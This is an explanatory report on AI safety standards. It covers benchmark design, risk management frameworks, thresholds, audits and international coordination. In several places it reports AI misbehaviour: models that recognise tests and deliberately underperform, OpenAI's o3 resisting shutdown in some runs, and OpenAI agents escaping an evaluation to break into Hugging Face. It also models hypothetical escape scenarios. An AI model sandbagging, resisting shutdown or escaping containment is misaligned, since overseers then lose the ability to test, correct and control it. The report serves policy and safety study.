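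Keeping a test secret makes its mistakes harder to find. The Princeton researchers found that a customer-service benchmark sometimes marked correct answers as wrong. They could check the grading because the questions were public. With a restricted annex, fewer people could look for such errors, so the approved laboratories would need to check each other's work.

An international annex would be even harder to arrange, since the United States and China are unlikely to share detailed weapons questions. Each country could keep its questions private and run them on the same set of openly available models. If one country's questions consistently produced lower scores, the others could adjust for the difference. The adjustment would work best if the tests ranked the models in roughly the same order.

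A test can also use harmless questions in place of dangerous ones, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* does to estimate ability. Outsiders can then check the whole test, but it could overestimate the danger if models are worse at weapons questions than at ordinary science.

### Tests that models outgrow

A test is saturated when the best models all score near the maximum, so it can no longer distinguish between them. AISI's shorter cyber tasks are already saturated. Mythos Preview solved the six longest of them every time, even with the low token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the limit. Before April 2025, no model had completed any of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks.

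A standard that listed fixed tasks could therefore be obsolete before publication. The committee could instead refer to a separate list of tasks, which a laboratory could update more often. The standard would specify how to choose new tasks, when to retire old ones and how to compare results between them. For example, the laboratory could test the same five models on the old and new tasks to show how a score of 60% on one set relates to a score on the other.

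The drawback is that whoever maintains the list can change how hard the test is without another vote. If the laboratory adds much harder tasks and the pass mark stays the same, a more dangerous model could pass. The committee could limit this by requiring public notice of each change, or by setting the pass mark in terms of the human expertise a task requires.

### Models that recognise a test

TC260 warns in its governance framework that a model may deliberately do badly on a test it recognises. Such a model may also refuse a request it would normally answer. The International Network advises evaluators to report when a model mentions being tested and to discuss how this could affect the results. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers don't yet have a reliable way to measure this.

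Laboratories can reduce the problem by making tests look more like ordinary use. They can also run the same task with and without obvious signs of a test, such as a fictional company name, and compare the results. A large difference would show that the score is unreliable, but finding no difference would be less informative, because the model might have recognised both versions as tests.

A standard could account for this by treating successes and failures differently. If a model completes a cyberattack in a properly run test, it has the ability under those conditions. A failure could have many causes, including poor instructions, a small budget or the model holding back. When the earlier version of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates industrial equipment, AISI cautioned that the model had got stuck on the ordinary computer systems and might still be good at attacking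 the industrial ones. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

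## What a standard for managing catastrophic risk would have to require

A test may show that a model can attack a company network, but somebody still has to decide whether to release the model and with which safeguards. Risk management standards set out how organisations should make such decisions, but none of the three main ones for AI (ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001) limits the capabilities a model may have. Frontier developers' own policies come closer to setting such limits, though they rarely explain how the limits were chosen.

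### The risk management cycle

ISO's *Risk management* (2018), better known as ISO 31000, divides the work into steps that an organisation repeats. Suppose a developer is preparing to release an AI agent that writes and runs software. It would do the following:

1. Set the scope and criteria: the developer decides which risks to cover and how much risk it will accept.
2. Identify: it lists what could go wrong, for example that a criminal group uses the agent to attack hospitals.
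3. Analyse: it estimates how likely such an attack is and how much harm it would do, taking existing safeguards into account.
4. Evaluate: it compares the estimate with its criteria.
5. Treat: if the risk is too high, it changes something, for example by checking users' identities, and then assesses the remaining risk.
6. Monitor and review: after release, it watches for attacks and checks whether its estimates were right.

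"Evaluation" here means comparing a risk with the criteria. AI developers also use the word for testing a model, which is part of the analysis step.

ISO 31000 suits any organisation, from a bakery to a bank. It contains guidelines, and ISO rules out its use for certification.

ISO/IEC 23894 applies the same cycle to AI. It lists typical sources of risk, such as complex surroundings and technology that isn't ready for its intended use. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), organisations following the standard should also study incidents involving similar systems and allow for their safeguards failing. They have to decide how to measure likelihood and harm, and how to treat risks that combine. But each organisation chooses how much risk to accept.

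ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI as a whole, including risk. The organisation identifies its role, such as developer or customer, and sets objectives, such as clear accountability or enough staff with AI expertise. Auditors can certify that an organisation meets the standard. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a CAICT report on AI safety governance, says model developers find the standard's abstract principles hard to put into practice. CAICT is leading work on a Chinese industry standard with more specific requirements for managing AI risk.

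### Certified without a limit

Suppose the developer of the software agent seeks certification to ISO/IEC 42001. It appoints a head of AI risk, trains its staff and keeps a register in which it rates each risk as low, medium or high. Under the developer's own criteria, the chief executive may accept a high risk after reading a written assessment.

Testers then find that the agent can break into a hospital network without human help. The risk team records this, rates the risk as high and proposes a warning in the terms of use. The chief executive reads the assessment, accepts the remaining risk and schedules a review in six months.

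An auditor could find all of this in order, because the company has criteria, applied them and kept records. But the agent can still attack hospitals, and the company could have followed the same procedure for an agent that could attack power stations.

Many users of ISO/IEC 42001 only buy AI products, so a limit on dangerous capabilities would be out of place in the standard. The certificate has some value because the records show who accepted the risk, which could matter in court after an attack. But it isn't evidence that the agent is safe.

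### Frontier safety frameworks

Frontier safety frameworks, the developers' own policies on severe risks, are more specific. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) describes how the 2025 versions of five frameworks worked.

Developers start with predefined risks, such as CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. OpenAI included a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing risks, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Requiring a risk to be measurable could exclude serious risks that nobody can measure yet, which may include some forms of loss of control.

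For each risk, developers set one or more capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they must add safeguards or stop. They usually describe each threshold as a scenario. The hospital agent's developer might set a threshold at "can break into a hospital network without human help".

Evaluation triggers determine when a model needs closer testing. Microsoft looked for early signs of a dangerous capability and tested in more depth if it found any. Anthropic assessed a model more fully if it was notably more capable than earlier ones.

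Developers also decide in advance what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic set safeguards for each of its AI Safety Levels, which were loosely based on the biosafety levels of American laboratories. Meta linked its thresholds to decisions to stop development, withhold the model from release, or release it.

Under a framework like this, the chief executive in the example could not simply accept the risk and add a warning. Once the agent crossed the threshold, the company would need the safeguards it had promised. But it could have set a higher threshold or promised weak safeguards, and it could revise its framework later.

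### The Oxford-led comparison

In October 2025, Ziosi and colleagues compared the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894. They also used ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety in standards generally, and ISO 14971, which covers medical devices. They took each step of risk management in turn and used the differences to make recommendations for future standards.

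| Step | Strengths of the standards | Strengths of the frameworks | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Top management is responsible, with separate oversight and enough resources | Reporting channels and outside testing | Protect people who report problems, and state when outside experts take part |
| Criteria | Based on likelihood and severity | Specific capability thresholds | Justify each threshold and link it to likelihood and severity |
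| Identification | A broad search that considers gaps in knowledge | Named frontier risks and attack scenarios | Explain how the developer finds new risks |
| Analysis | Several methods, including checks on existing safeguards | Detailed model tests, with triggers for deeper ones | Combine methods and translate the results into likelihood and severity |
| Evaluation | Documented decisions, repeated after adding safeguards | A direct link from results to release decisions | Set the options in advance, and evaluate before and after adding safeguards |
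| Treatment | A justified plan and a judgement on the remaining risk | Safeguards specific to AI, such as misuse filters and staged release | Show that safeguards work and say how much risk remains |

The gap between AI and aviation is widest on risk criteria. In aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely must occur less than once per billion flight hours. AI developers rarely attach a probability to their thresholds. Without one, nobody can tell whether a "high" cyber risk is as serious as a "high" biological risk, even within one company.

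Under ISO 14971, medical device makers may rely on the risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically checking how the differences between the devices could cause harm. AI developers also use results from similar models to decide how much testing a new model needs, but Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether they check the differences this carefully. The check matters because a new model might have the same test scores as an old one but be much better at using outside tools.

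The comparison covers published documents, so it doesn't show how well companies follow their frameworks or what else they do internally. It also doesn't examine in detail ISO/IEC 42001, the standard in this group that AI companies can use for certification. Still, the comparison's recommendations could well influence an international standard, because its second author, James Gealy, leads SC 42's preliminary work on AI safety.

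### CAICT's ranking and the problem of rare, extreme harm

Linking thresholds to likelihood and severity is hardest for harms that have never happened. In a report published in November 2025, CAICT suggested setting priorities by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT gives top priority to severe and likely risks that already appear in current systems. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries are a medium priority because they are likely but do relatively little harm. Loss of control is a medium-low priority. CAICT considers it extremely severe but unlikely in the near term, and considers the technology immature.

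The table compares a data leak with a loss of control. Both the numbers and the rule of adding up the scores are invented.

| | Data leak | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Probability per year | 90% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Harm if it happens | $20 million | $1 trillion |
| Severity score (1–5) | 2 | 5 |
| Likelihood score (1–5) | 5 | 1 |
| Maturity score (1–5) | 5 | 1 |
| Total score | 12 | 7 |
| Expected loss per year | $18 million | $100 million |

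The data leak ranks first by total score, but loss of control has more than five times the expected loss (probability multiplied by harm). The rankings differ because the five-point scale compresses the differences. Loss of control does 50,000 times as much harm but scores only three points higher for severity. The maturity score also partly repeats the likelihood score, since a loss of control is less likely if today's systems are too weak to cause one.

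The ranking by expected loss depends on the probability of loss of control, which nobody knows. If that probability were 1 in 1,000,000, the expected loss would be only $1 million, and the data leak would rank first on both measures. The two expected losses would be equal at a probability of about 1 in 56,000.

Past experience can't settle this. To show with 95% confidence that the yearly probability is below 1 in 10,000, the world would need about 30,000 years without a catastrophe. Researchers can instead break a scenario into steps and estimate each one, as *Open Problems* reports they have done in nine risk models for cyberattacks. For loss of control, an invented estimate might look like this:

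- an agent tries to escape in a given year: 10%
- it gets past its containment: 20%
- its operators fail to stop it: 5%
- the escape leads to vast harm: 10%

Multiplying these estimates gives 1 in 10,000. But if every estimate were wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the true figure could be as high as 1 in 120 or as low as 1 in 810,000. The order of the risks reverses within this range, so the calculation doesn't show which should come first.

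This uncertainty is a good argument for CAICT's ranking, especially when money and staff are limited. Suppose a company can halve the risk of a data leak for $1 million, which reduces its expected loss by $9 million a year. Even at the higher probability of 1 in 10,000, spending the same amount on loss of control would have to cut that risk by 9% to match this. At 1 in 1,000,000, eliminating the risk entirely would reduce the expected loss by only $1 million a year. Security engineers know how to prevent many leaks, but it would be very hard to show that a research project had cut the risk of losing control by 9%. Expected loss is also easy to abuse, because anyone can make a project look worthwhile by assuming a large enough disaster.

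CAICT calls for long-term monitoring of loss of control and technical preparation for it. In its January 2026 report, it advises companies to decide how much frontier risk they will accept and acknowledges that the probability of someone using AI for biochemical weapons is hard to calculate.

However, a standard can take years to write, so a committee that waits until loss of control is likely will probably finish too late. The evidence has also changed. CAICT's January report cites a Palisade Research experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 runs. In July 2026, escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Neither was a catastrophe, but both make it harder to call the technology immature.

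Another weakness of expected loss is that it treats all harm as a sum of money. A company can compensate its customers and fix the flaw after a data leak, but nobody could compensate for or reverse a permanent loss of control of an AI system. A standards committee could therefore use a ranking like CAICT's for ordinary harms and set separate minimum requirements for catastrophic ones.

### Drafting minimum requirements

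The drafts below show what such requirements might say, and similar text could go into the framework that INCITS is developing in the United States. In *Open Problems*, Ziosi and colleagues sort the difficulties into three types: a lack of scientific consensus, conflict with established risk management, and poor implementation of practices that experts already agree on, which is the type a standards committee can do most about.

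#### Thresholds

Before training a model, the developer must publish a threshold for each catastrophic risk. The developer must also describe the test it will use, the safeguards it will add and the harm that could follow if a model crosses the threshold.

Current science partly supports this. Laboratories can measure many capabilities, but the link between thresholds and harm is weak, and *Open Problems* classifies that weakness as a conflict with established risk management.

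British nuclear regulation shows what a stronger link could look like. A risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the usual principle is to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. Numbers like these would be premature for frontier AI, because developers could not show they had met them. A committee could instead require a safety margin, which NIST recommends and the EU's Code of Practice includes. Developers' own frameworks often lack one.

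#### Who sets acceptable risk

A public authority sets the maximum acceptable risk after consulting people outside the industry. A developer may set a stricter limit for itself but not a looser one.

People have to judge how much danger is worth accepting for the benefits of AI, and scientific evidence can inform that judgment but can't settle it. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. A standards body could write the rest of an AI standard and leave a regulator to set the acceptable level of risk.

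The authority would also need to set a baseline. Many developers consider marginal risk, but they measure it against different things. If each company compares its new model with the latest one on the market, every increase may look small. But after ten releases that each raise the risk by 5%, it would be 63% higher than at the start.

A standard may need to limit the total risk as well as each individual risk. If five independent risks are all just below a yearly limit of 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one of them happens in a given year is about 1 in 2,000. Researchers have no agreed way to add up risks as different as cyberattacks and manipulation, so a limit on the total would be hard to apply.

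#### Evidence before deployment

> Before releasing a model or using it internally, the developer must explain in writing why the remaining risk is acceptable. It must attach its evidence and state what could prove the argument wrong. A named senior manager must approve the document.

Engineers in several industries call such a document a safety case. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have used safety cases for some AI risks. An auditor could easily check that one exists and that its evidence matches its claims.

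Science doesn't yet support treating a safety case as proof of safety, because a safety case can't rule out dangers nobody has thought of. *Open Problems* warns that such a case may create false confidence when the risks are numerous or poorly understood. The evidence that safeguards work is often weak too. In one public competition, participants produced over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven developers.

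The draft includes internal use because developers often use their most advanced models themselves before releasing them. Outsiders know much less about how companies make decisions about internal use.

#### Incident reporting

Within 72 hours, the developer must report any case in which a model escapes its test environment, disables a safeguard or gives someone substantial help with a catastrophic attack, even if no harm follows. Within 60 days, the developer must report what it has changed.

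The incident reporting requirement needs the least new science. Aviation and cybersecurity already have reporting systems, and Ziosi and colleagues attribute the remaining problems mainly to poor implementation. Databases of AI incidents use different definitions and formats, and only a small fraction of reports lead to a visible response. This is why the draft names specific events and requires a second report.

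The committee would still have to define "substantial help". Regulators could receive more reports than they can read if the definition included every answer that a chatbot should have refused, but they would miss early warnings if it included only successful attacks.

#### Outside review

An assessor that the developer did not choose and cannot dismiss must check the main claims in the safety case. The developer must give the assessor enough access to do so. The assessor may publish its conclusions, but not details that would help attackers.

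A committee could adopt the rules on independence now. In many early AI audits, the developer chose and paid the assessor, decided what the assessor would examine, and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Proposed solutions include a shared fund to pay for audits and a list of assessors whom a regulator assigns in rotation. Few organisations have the expertise and computing power to carry out these audits, so a shortage of assessors could cause delays.

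Experts disagree more about how much access assessors should have to a model. An assessor who sees only the model's answers can miss dangers that would show up in its training data or internal workings. But deeper access makes it easier for someone to steal the model or leak secrets. Until experts agree more, a standard could require assessors to state what access they had and which claims they could not check.

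#### Conditions for stopping

The developer must show that a model's risk is acceptable before releasing it. If a model escapes containment or resists shutdown, the developer must pause its training and use until an outside assessor confirms that the problem is fixed. The developer must name the person who can order a pause, and must practise the procedure every year.

The rule on release follows established practice. Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, an organisation keeps reducing and re-evaluating a risk until it is acceptable. If the organisation can't make the risk acceptable, it shouldn't release the product.

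Pausing is harder to justify scientifically because nobody knows how well an escape or a refusal to shut down predicts a catastrophe. The draft uses these events as triggers because people can observe them, but would find it hard to agree whether a probability had passed 1 in 10,000. Some pauses would prove unnecessary. An assessor might also struggle to confirm that a repair worked if the model behaves well only when it recognises a test.

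A state could also order a pause itself. AI Safety in China reports that Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants China's central government to have the power to suspend high-risk AI development, under strict conditions to prevent abuse.

For open models, a pause would not affect the copies that people have already downloaded, so the developer has to meet the requirements before release.

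## The case for and against relying on standards

The case for making standards the main defence against frontier risks needs four premises:

1. Standards can keep pace with the technology.
2. Developers will follow them.
3. Following them lowers the risk of a catastrophe.
4. Rival states can agree on them.

A critic has to refute only one of the four premises. If each had an independent 70% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true would be about 24%. Supporters can also make a more modest claim, that standards help alongside laws. This claim can hold without the second premise, because a law can supply the pressure to comply.

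### Can standards keep pace?

METR, a research organisation, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In 2026, Anthropic and AISI both estimated that this length had recently been doubling about every four months. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025), a study based on interviews with 50 experts on AI standards, reports that ISO projects take 18, 24 or 36 months. If task length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) during a project of *T* months.

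| Length of project | Doublings at four months each | Growth in task length | Growth if doubling takes seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 4.5 | 23-fold | 6-fold |
| 24 months | 6 | 64-fold | 11-fold |
| 36 months | 9 | 512-fold | 35-fold |

Suppose the best model can do a one-hour task when a committee starts work. After two years, the best model could do a 64-hour task (eight working days), and after three years, a 512-hour task (about 13 weeks of full-time work).

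These figures extrapolate a trend whose recent measurements are uncertain, since METR considers its results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The last column of the table uses seven months because that was roughly the doubling time between 2019 and 2025. Task length doesn't measure danger, so a 64-fold increase doesn't make a model 64 times as dangerous. But even with an 11-fold increase, the committee would publish a standard for much stronger models than it had in mind when it started.

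Formal bodies have faster procedures, but Roberts and Ziosi consider them still too slow for AI and warn that they make it easier for companies to get their own text through, because fewer people examine it. Their interviewees also complained that efforts to include more people had slowed the work, since newcomers reopened questions that the group had nearly settled. A committee that speeds up its work may therefore increase industry influence, and one that brings in more people to limit that influence may slow down.

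The usual reply is to set the procedure in the standard and put the values, such as the tasks, computing budget and pass mark, in a frequently revised annex. With a new annex every six months, task length would grow about 2.8-fold between editions if it doubled every four months.

Roberts and Ziosi propose a similar division of work between institutions. Formal bodies would write "trailing-edge" standards on well-established matters. More agile groups, such as AI safety institutes and MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, would write the detailed specifications. MLCommons already has a formal link to the ISO and IEC committees, but the safety institutes' links seem weak.

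Procedures can also go out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of rules that decide which models need risk management based on the computing power used in training. Developers can now improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers, so changing the threshold in an annex may not be enough to fix such a rule. A procedure that starts with a test just before release would have come too late for the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

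The objection that standards develop too slowly is a reason to keep detailed tests out of both standards and laws. It doesn't favor laws over standards, because major legislation also takes years. Standards can probably keep pace on matters like who may approve a release, what records a developer keeps and how quickly it reports an incident. The tests themselves can keep pace only if someone outside the committee has the money and authority to update them.

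### Will developers follow them?

A railway company has a good reason to follow the standard for track width, because otherwise its trains can't run on other companies' tracks. Frontier AI safety standards lack this advantage, because the developer pays for the safeguards while most of the benefit goes to people who might otherwise be victims of an attack.

Suppose that following a standard costs a developer €30 million and reduces the expected harm from its model by €200 million. If the developer would have paid only €5 million of that harm in damages, it loses €25 million by complying, while society as a whole gains €170 million. Complying may also delay a release while a competitor goes ahead. *Supporting global coordination in AI development*, a post introducing a 2019 report by Peter Cihon, raises the concern that competition could lead developers to invest too little in safety. Cihon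 nonetheless sees international standards as a way to coordinate developers.

The record so far supports the sceptics. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that few organisations adopt international AI standards, with ISO/IEC 42001 a partial exception, and that OpenAI and several other developers are largely absent from the standards committees. Developers have similar reasons to neglect their public commitments, and they have kept those little better. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls global compliance with the frontier safety commitments made at the 2024 Seoul summit patchy, and says none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled theirs.

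Customers could push developers to comply with standards, as large retailers do with their suppliers. But businesses in every sector buy AI, so no single customer has that much power over a frontier developer. A model's certificate may also lose its value quickly, because developers keep changing their models.

Insurers may be well placed to encourage good standards. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, expects them to want standards that are auditable, detailed and current enough to help them set prices. An insurer that charges less to developers who follow a good standard gives them a reason to follow it, and it loses money if the standard is worthless. But an insurer's loss stops at the policy limit. Under a policy that covers up to $500 million, it pays the same for a $1 billion disaster as for a $1 trillion one, so its prices give developers little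 reason to prevent the larger one.

Legal pressure looks stronger than either, and a standard can gain it in several ways. Roberts and Ziosi expect companies to use the European standards widely because the AI Act rewards them for it. It is less clear whether companies will also apply those standards outside Europe.

How much the remaining free riders matter depends on the type of risk. If nine out of ten equally risky developers follow a good standard, the total risk of loss of control falls considerably, because the nine have reduced their share of it. But if the tenth developer's model is as capable as the others, the standard does little to prevent misuse, because an attacker can choose that model.

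Openly released models make misuse even harder to prevent, because users can remove the safeguards. If nearly every company with closed models followed the standards, that would therefore protect the public only until an open model became as capable as theirs.

### Industry influence

The third premise, that following standards lowers the risk, depends partly on who writes them. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, found 143 people who publicly said they worked on JTC 21, the European AI standards committee. Of these, 55% represented corporations (54 people) or consultancies (24), 16% came from universities and think tanks, and 9% came from civil society.

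The sample could be misleading, since corporate experts may be more likely to advertise their work online. The European Commission (2025) replied that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts. It acknowledged that industry was in the majority, but called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. The two sides roughly agree on the committee's makeup but disagree about whether it is a problem.

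A majority has more influence when its members agree, and a multinational company can join the national bodies of several countries and send like-minded experts through each. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, says that a draft often begins as an empty page with a call for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy can shape the draft from the start.

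Technology companies can also devote more time to standards than civil society can. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees contrasted experts whom companies pay to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five hours.

The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that it can refuse to endorse a finished standard, and that about a dozen officials reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts for the AI Act in February 2025. But it cannot interfere with the technical content if the text follows the correct procedure and matches the law. If the law requires only "appropriate" testing, a standard with fairly easy tests might pass this review.

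Taking the work away from standards bodies would not necessarily remove industry influence. Experts appointed by the European Commission wrote the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and Kroet (2025) reports that two campaign groups accused technology companies of weakening its rules on advanced AI. Excluding industry would also cause problems. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, recommends that standards bodies include industry experts so that the bodies learn before publication what developers cannot implement. A practical test of a draft standard is whether it would make any leading developer do something new.

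### False assurance

Even a well-meant standard can give people more confidence than it should. Shrishak points out that a company can meet every requirement of a standard on biased data, comply with the law and still have a system that does harm. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs JTC 21, says standards bodies tend to focus more on process than on specific outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce.

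Whether a weak certificate is better than none depends on how people react to it. Suppose 10 out of 100 models are dangerous, and an audit detects half of these without rejecting any safe ones. It certifies 95 models, of which 5 are dangerous, so the share of dangerous models falls from 10% to about 5.3%. But if companies trust the certificate and connect certified models to twice as many power stations and hospitals than they otherwise would, the expected number of accidents is slightly higher than it would be without the audit.

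A stricter standard doesn't automatically help. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that rigid standards may lead auditors to tick boxes and miss the actual risks, while flexible ones let developers shop around for a favourable opinion. The paper proposes an institution to supervise the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditing of listed companies in the United States. The new institution would set minimum standards for auditors, accredit them and be able to fine them.

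This would deal with careless auditors, but it would help less when a model can recognise a test and deliberately fail it, because an honest auditor would get the same misleading result. A certificate could at least list its expiry date and the dangers the audit did not cover, so that a hospital would not treat a test for cyber misuse as proof that an agent will obey its operators.

### Standardising too early or too late

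Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on managing frontier risks, and note that most existing AI risk standards predate general-purpose models. A committee that writes a detailed test now might choose the wrong one. Companies would then build their procedures around that test, and a regulator in Europe would have to explain why passing it was not enough.

This has already happened to some extent with bias. Many existing bias standards assume a system that sorts people into groups, such as one that accepts or rejects job applicants. A tester can count how many men and women the system accepts. A language model writes text, so there is often nothing as simple to count, and Roberts and Ziosi question whether the older standards apply. A standard for biological risk could become outdated in the same way if it tested only what a chatbot knows, because it would not cover an agent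 that orders materials and operates laboratory equipment.

Waiting has drawbacks too, because the legal duties already exist. The EU has required evaluations of the most capable models since August 2025, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Without a common method, each auditor will choose its own. Suppose five audit firms each have a 20% chance of passing a dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that could try all five and publish only the best result would get a pass for that model 67% of the time.

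*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) warns that separate national efforts are likely to produce the kind of overlapping rules that have caused failures in other fields. A developer might pay for three audits whose results nobody can compare. Companies may also set their own standards if formal bodies wait too long. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that it will be too late to add common standards and certification once corporate practices are entrenched. The paper cites the internet, where the quickly developed TCP/IP protocols beat OSI, a set of standards from formal bodies.

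If all auditors used the same method, they would all miss the same things. A committee could therefore require every auditor to run a small set of tests and leave them free to add others. For now, this seems better than a detailed standard or no standard, provided the required tests expire well before the customary five-year review.

### Can rivals agree?

The United States, China and the EU all treat AI standards as part of their strategies for competing in new technologies. In the Brookings Institution report *Small Yards, Big Tents*, Kerry (2024) warns that they could start a "standardization arms race". China has openly tried to steer international standards towards its interests, especially in mobile networks. The United States and Europe have responded with strategies that give their governments a larger role, which Kerry thinks could damage the system they are trying to protect.

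Still, Kerry's evidence about what happens inside the committees is fairly encouraging. Participants told him that Chinese delegates had often been constructive. When China tried to manipulate the process, it had little success because the committees rejected most weak proposals.

Researchers in rival countries also share some methods without any formal agreement. AI Frontiers reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory used Inspect, testing software from Britain's AISI, and that the laboratory's studies of frontier risks increasingly resemble British and American ones. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for countries to jointly develop open testing platforms, sets of test questions and tools for assessing risk.

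However, countries that agree on how to test AI models may still test for different things. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT finds that Chinese and foreign safety tests overlap in approach but differ in focus. Foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks, while Chinese tests concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. Even with the same vocabulary and software, the two sides could learn little about each other's most dangerous models.

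National security makes international cooperation on standards harder. The American standards strategy that Kerry examines describes the federal government as "uniquely suited" to lead on national security standards. Tests of whether AI can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons belong in that category, so governments may keep the most important tests away from international committees. Trade restrictions also discourage informal contact. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of China's AI safety network, on its Entity List, which restricts trade with listed organisations. AI Frontiers expects the listing to discourage scientific discussion, though it doesn't forbid it.

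States might find it easier to agree on standards for loss of control than for misuse. A country's intelligence services can use a model that is skilled at breaking into networks and would not want its test scores published, but no government has a use for a model that ignores an order to shut down. China and the United States could therefore run the same shutdown test on their own models and exchange the failure rates, without agreeing on what rate is acceptable. Each would still have to trust that the other had tested its best model and reported the result honestly.

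Work could start with any of the proposed groups of countries, from a few allies to the full membership of SC 42. Countries in any of these groups would still need secrecy about weapons, so the fourth premise seems plausible for terms, incident formats and some test methods, but doubtful for limits on dangerous capabilities.

### Standards first, law first or a power to halt development

People who expect standards to adapt quickly, and who worry more about bad laws than slow ones, tend to favour starting with standards. *Position* (2026), which calls for ISO-like protocols and "not just laws", is close to this view. It acknowledges the objection that standards, like other rules, can slow innovation and favour large companies that can afford to comply. The longer a legislature waits to pass an AI law, the more it relies on standards in practice. In China, a senior legislator, Zhou Guangquan,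 saw no immediate urgency for a comprehensive AI law, according to MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025).

Relying on standards lets experts correct a poor test without a political fight. The main weakness is the assumption that developers will follow voluntary standards, since a developer that ignores one may save money and release its model sooner.

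Others would have the legislature decide in law who has duties, who enforces them and how much risk is acceptable, and leave a standards committee to work out how to measure that risk. Some Chinese officials have called for a similar combination of precise legal limits, ethical guidelines and technical standards (Jiang, 2025, *Officials call for legal 'red lines' to guide AI growth*).

A law can make free riders comply, at least within one country. It also gives the hardest value judgements to people whom voters or a government can hold accountable. Many of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees doubted that standards bodies could handle such judgements. Karen Yeung and Shaw go further, arguing in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* that the Commission should take charge of politically contested digital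 standards and issue them as "common specifications".

The drawback is that the law may be out of date before the standards are ready. Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) recommends legislation that moves "fast in small steps", because the wider effects of a new technology may take about ten years to become visible. For frontier AI, this could mean passing a short law on incident reporting now and adding duties later. But this approach works only if the early mistakes are small enough to correct.

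The legal scholar Zhou Hui, who led one of the two groups of Chinese scholars that have drafted model AI laws, starts from the possibility that standards are not enough. In an essay that AI Safety in China summarises, he cites scientists' warnings that misaligned superintelligent systems could threaten human survival. He wants the State Council, China's central government, to have the power to suspend high-risk AI as a temporary "safety valve", with strict criteria for its use.

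Zhou doesn't want to stop AI development in general. His safety valve would follow a comprehensive AI law that also promotes the industry. Nanchang University's account of a lecture he gave there says that he also supports open-source AI and a "negative list" for licensing, under which only the listed activities normally need permission. By contrast, the open letter that China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) discusses calls for a temporary prohibition on developing superintelligence. The letter's proposal would stop development before any particular system had shown signs of danger, whereas Zhou's would let it continue until something met the criteria.

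A power to suspend development most directly addresses the problem of pace, because a government can issue an order in days. It also doesn't require a committee to know in advance which test will reveal the danger. But the criteria for using it are hard to set. Officials could use the power against a company they dislike if a general fear of superintelligence is enough to justify it, but they may act too late if they must wait for proof that a system threatens human survival. A standard could help by defining observable triggers, such as an escape or a refusal to shut down.

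The State Council could not stop developers in California, and it might hesitate to stop Chinese developers while American ones continued. A report from the World Internet Conference, which AI Safety in China also summarises, suggests international emergency protocols for suspending risky experiments and halting model deployment. Rivals would have to agree on these protocols, as they would on standards, but the subject is more sensitive.

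Zhou acknowledges that Chinese legal scholars don't yet agree on the need for a comprehensive AI law, so the State Council is unlikely to gain this power soon. If it did, it would also need a way to decide when to lift a suspension. Officials could see that a model had escaped, but before letting the developer continue, they would need a test good enough to show that the next version would not escape.
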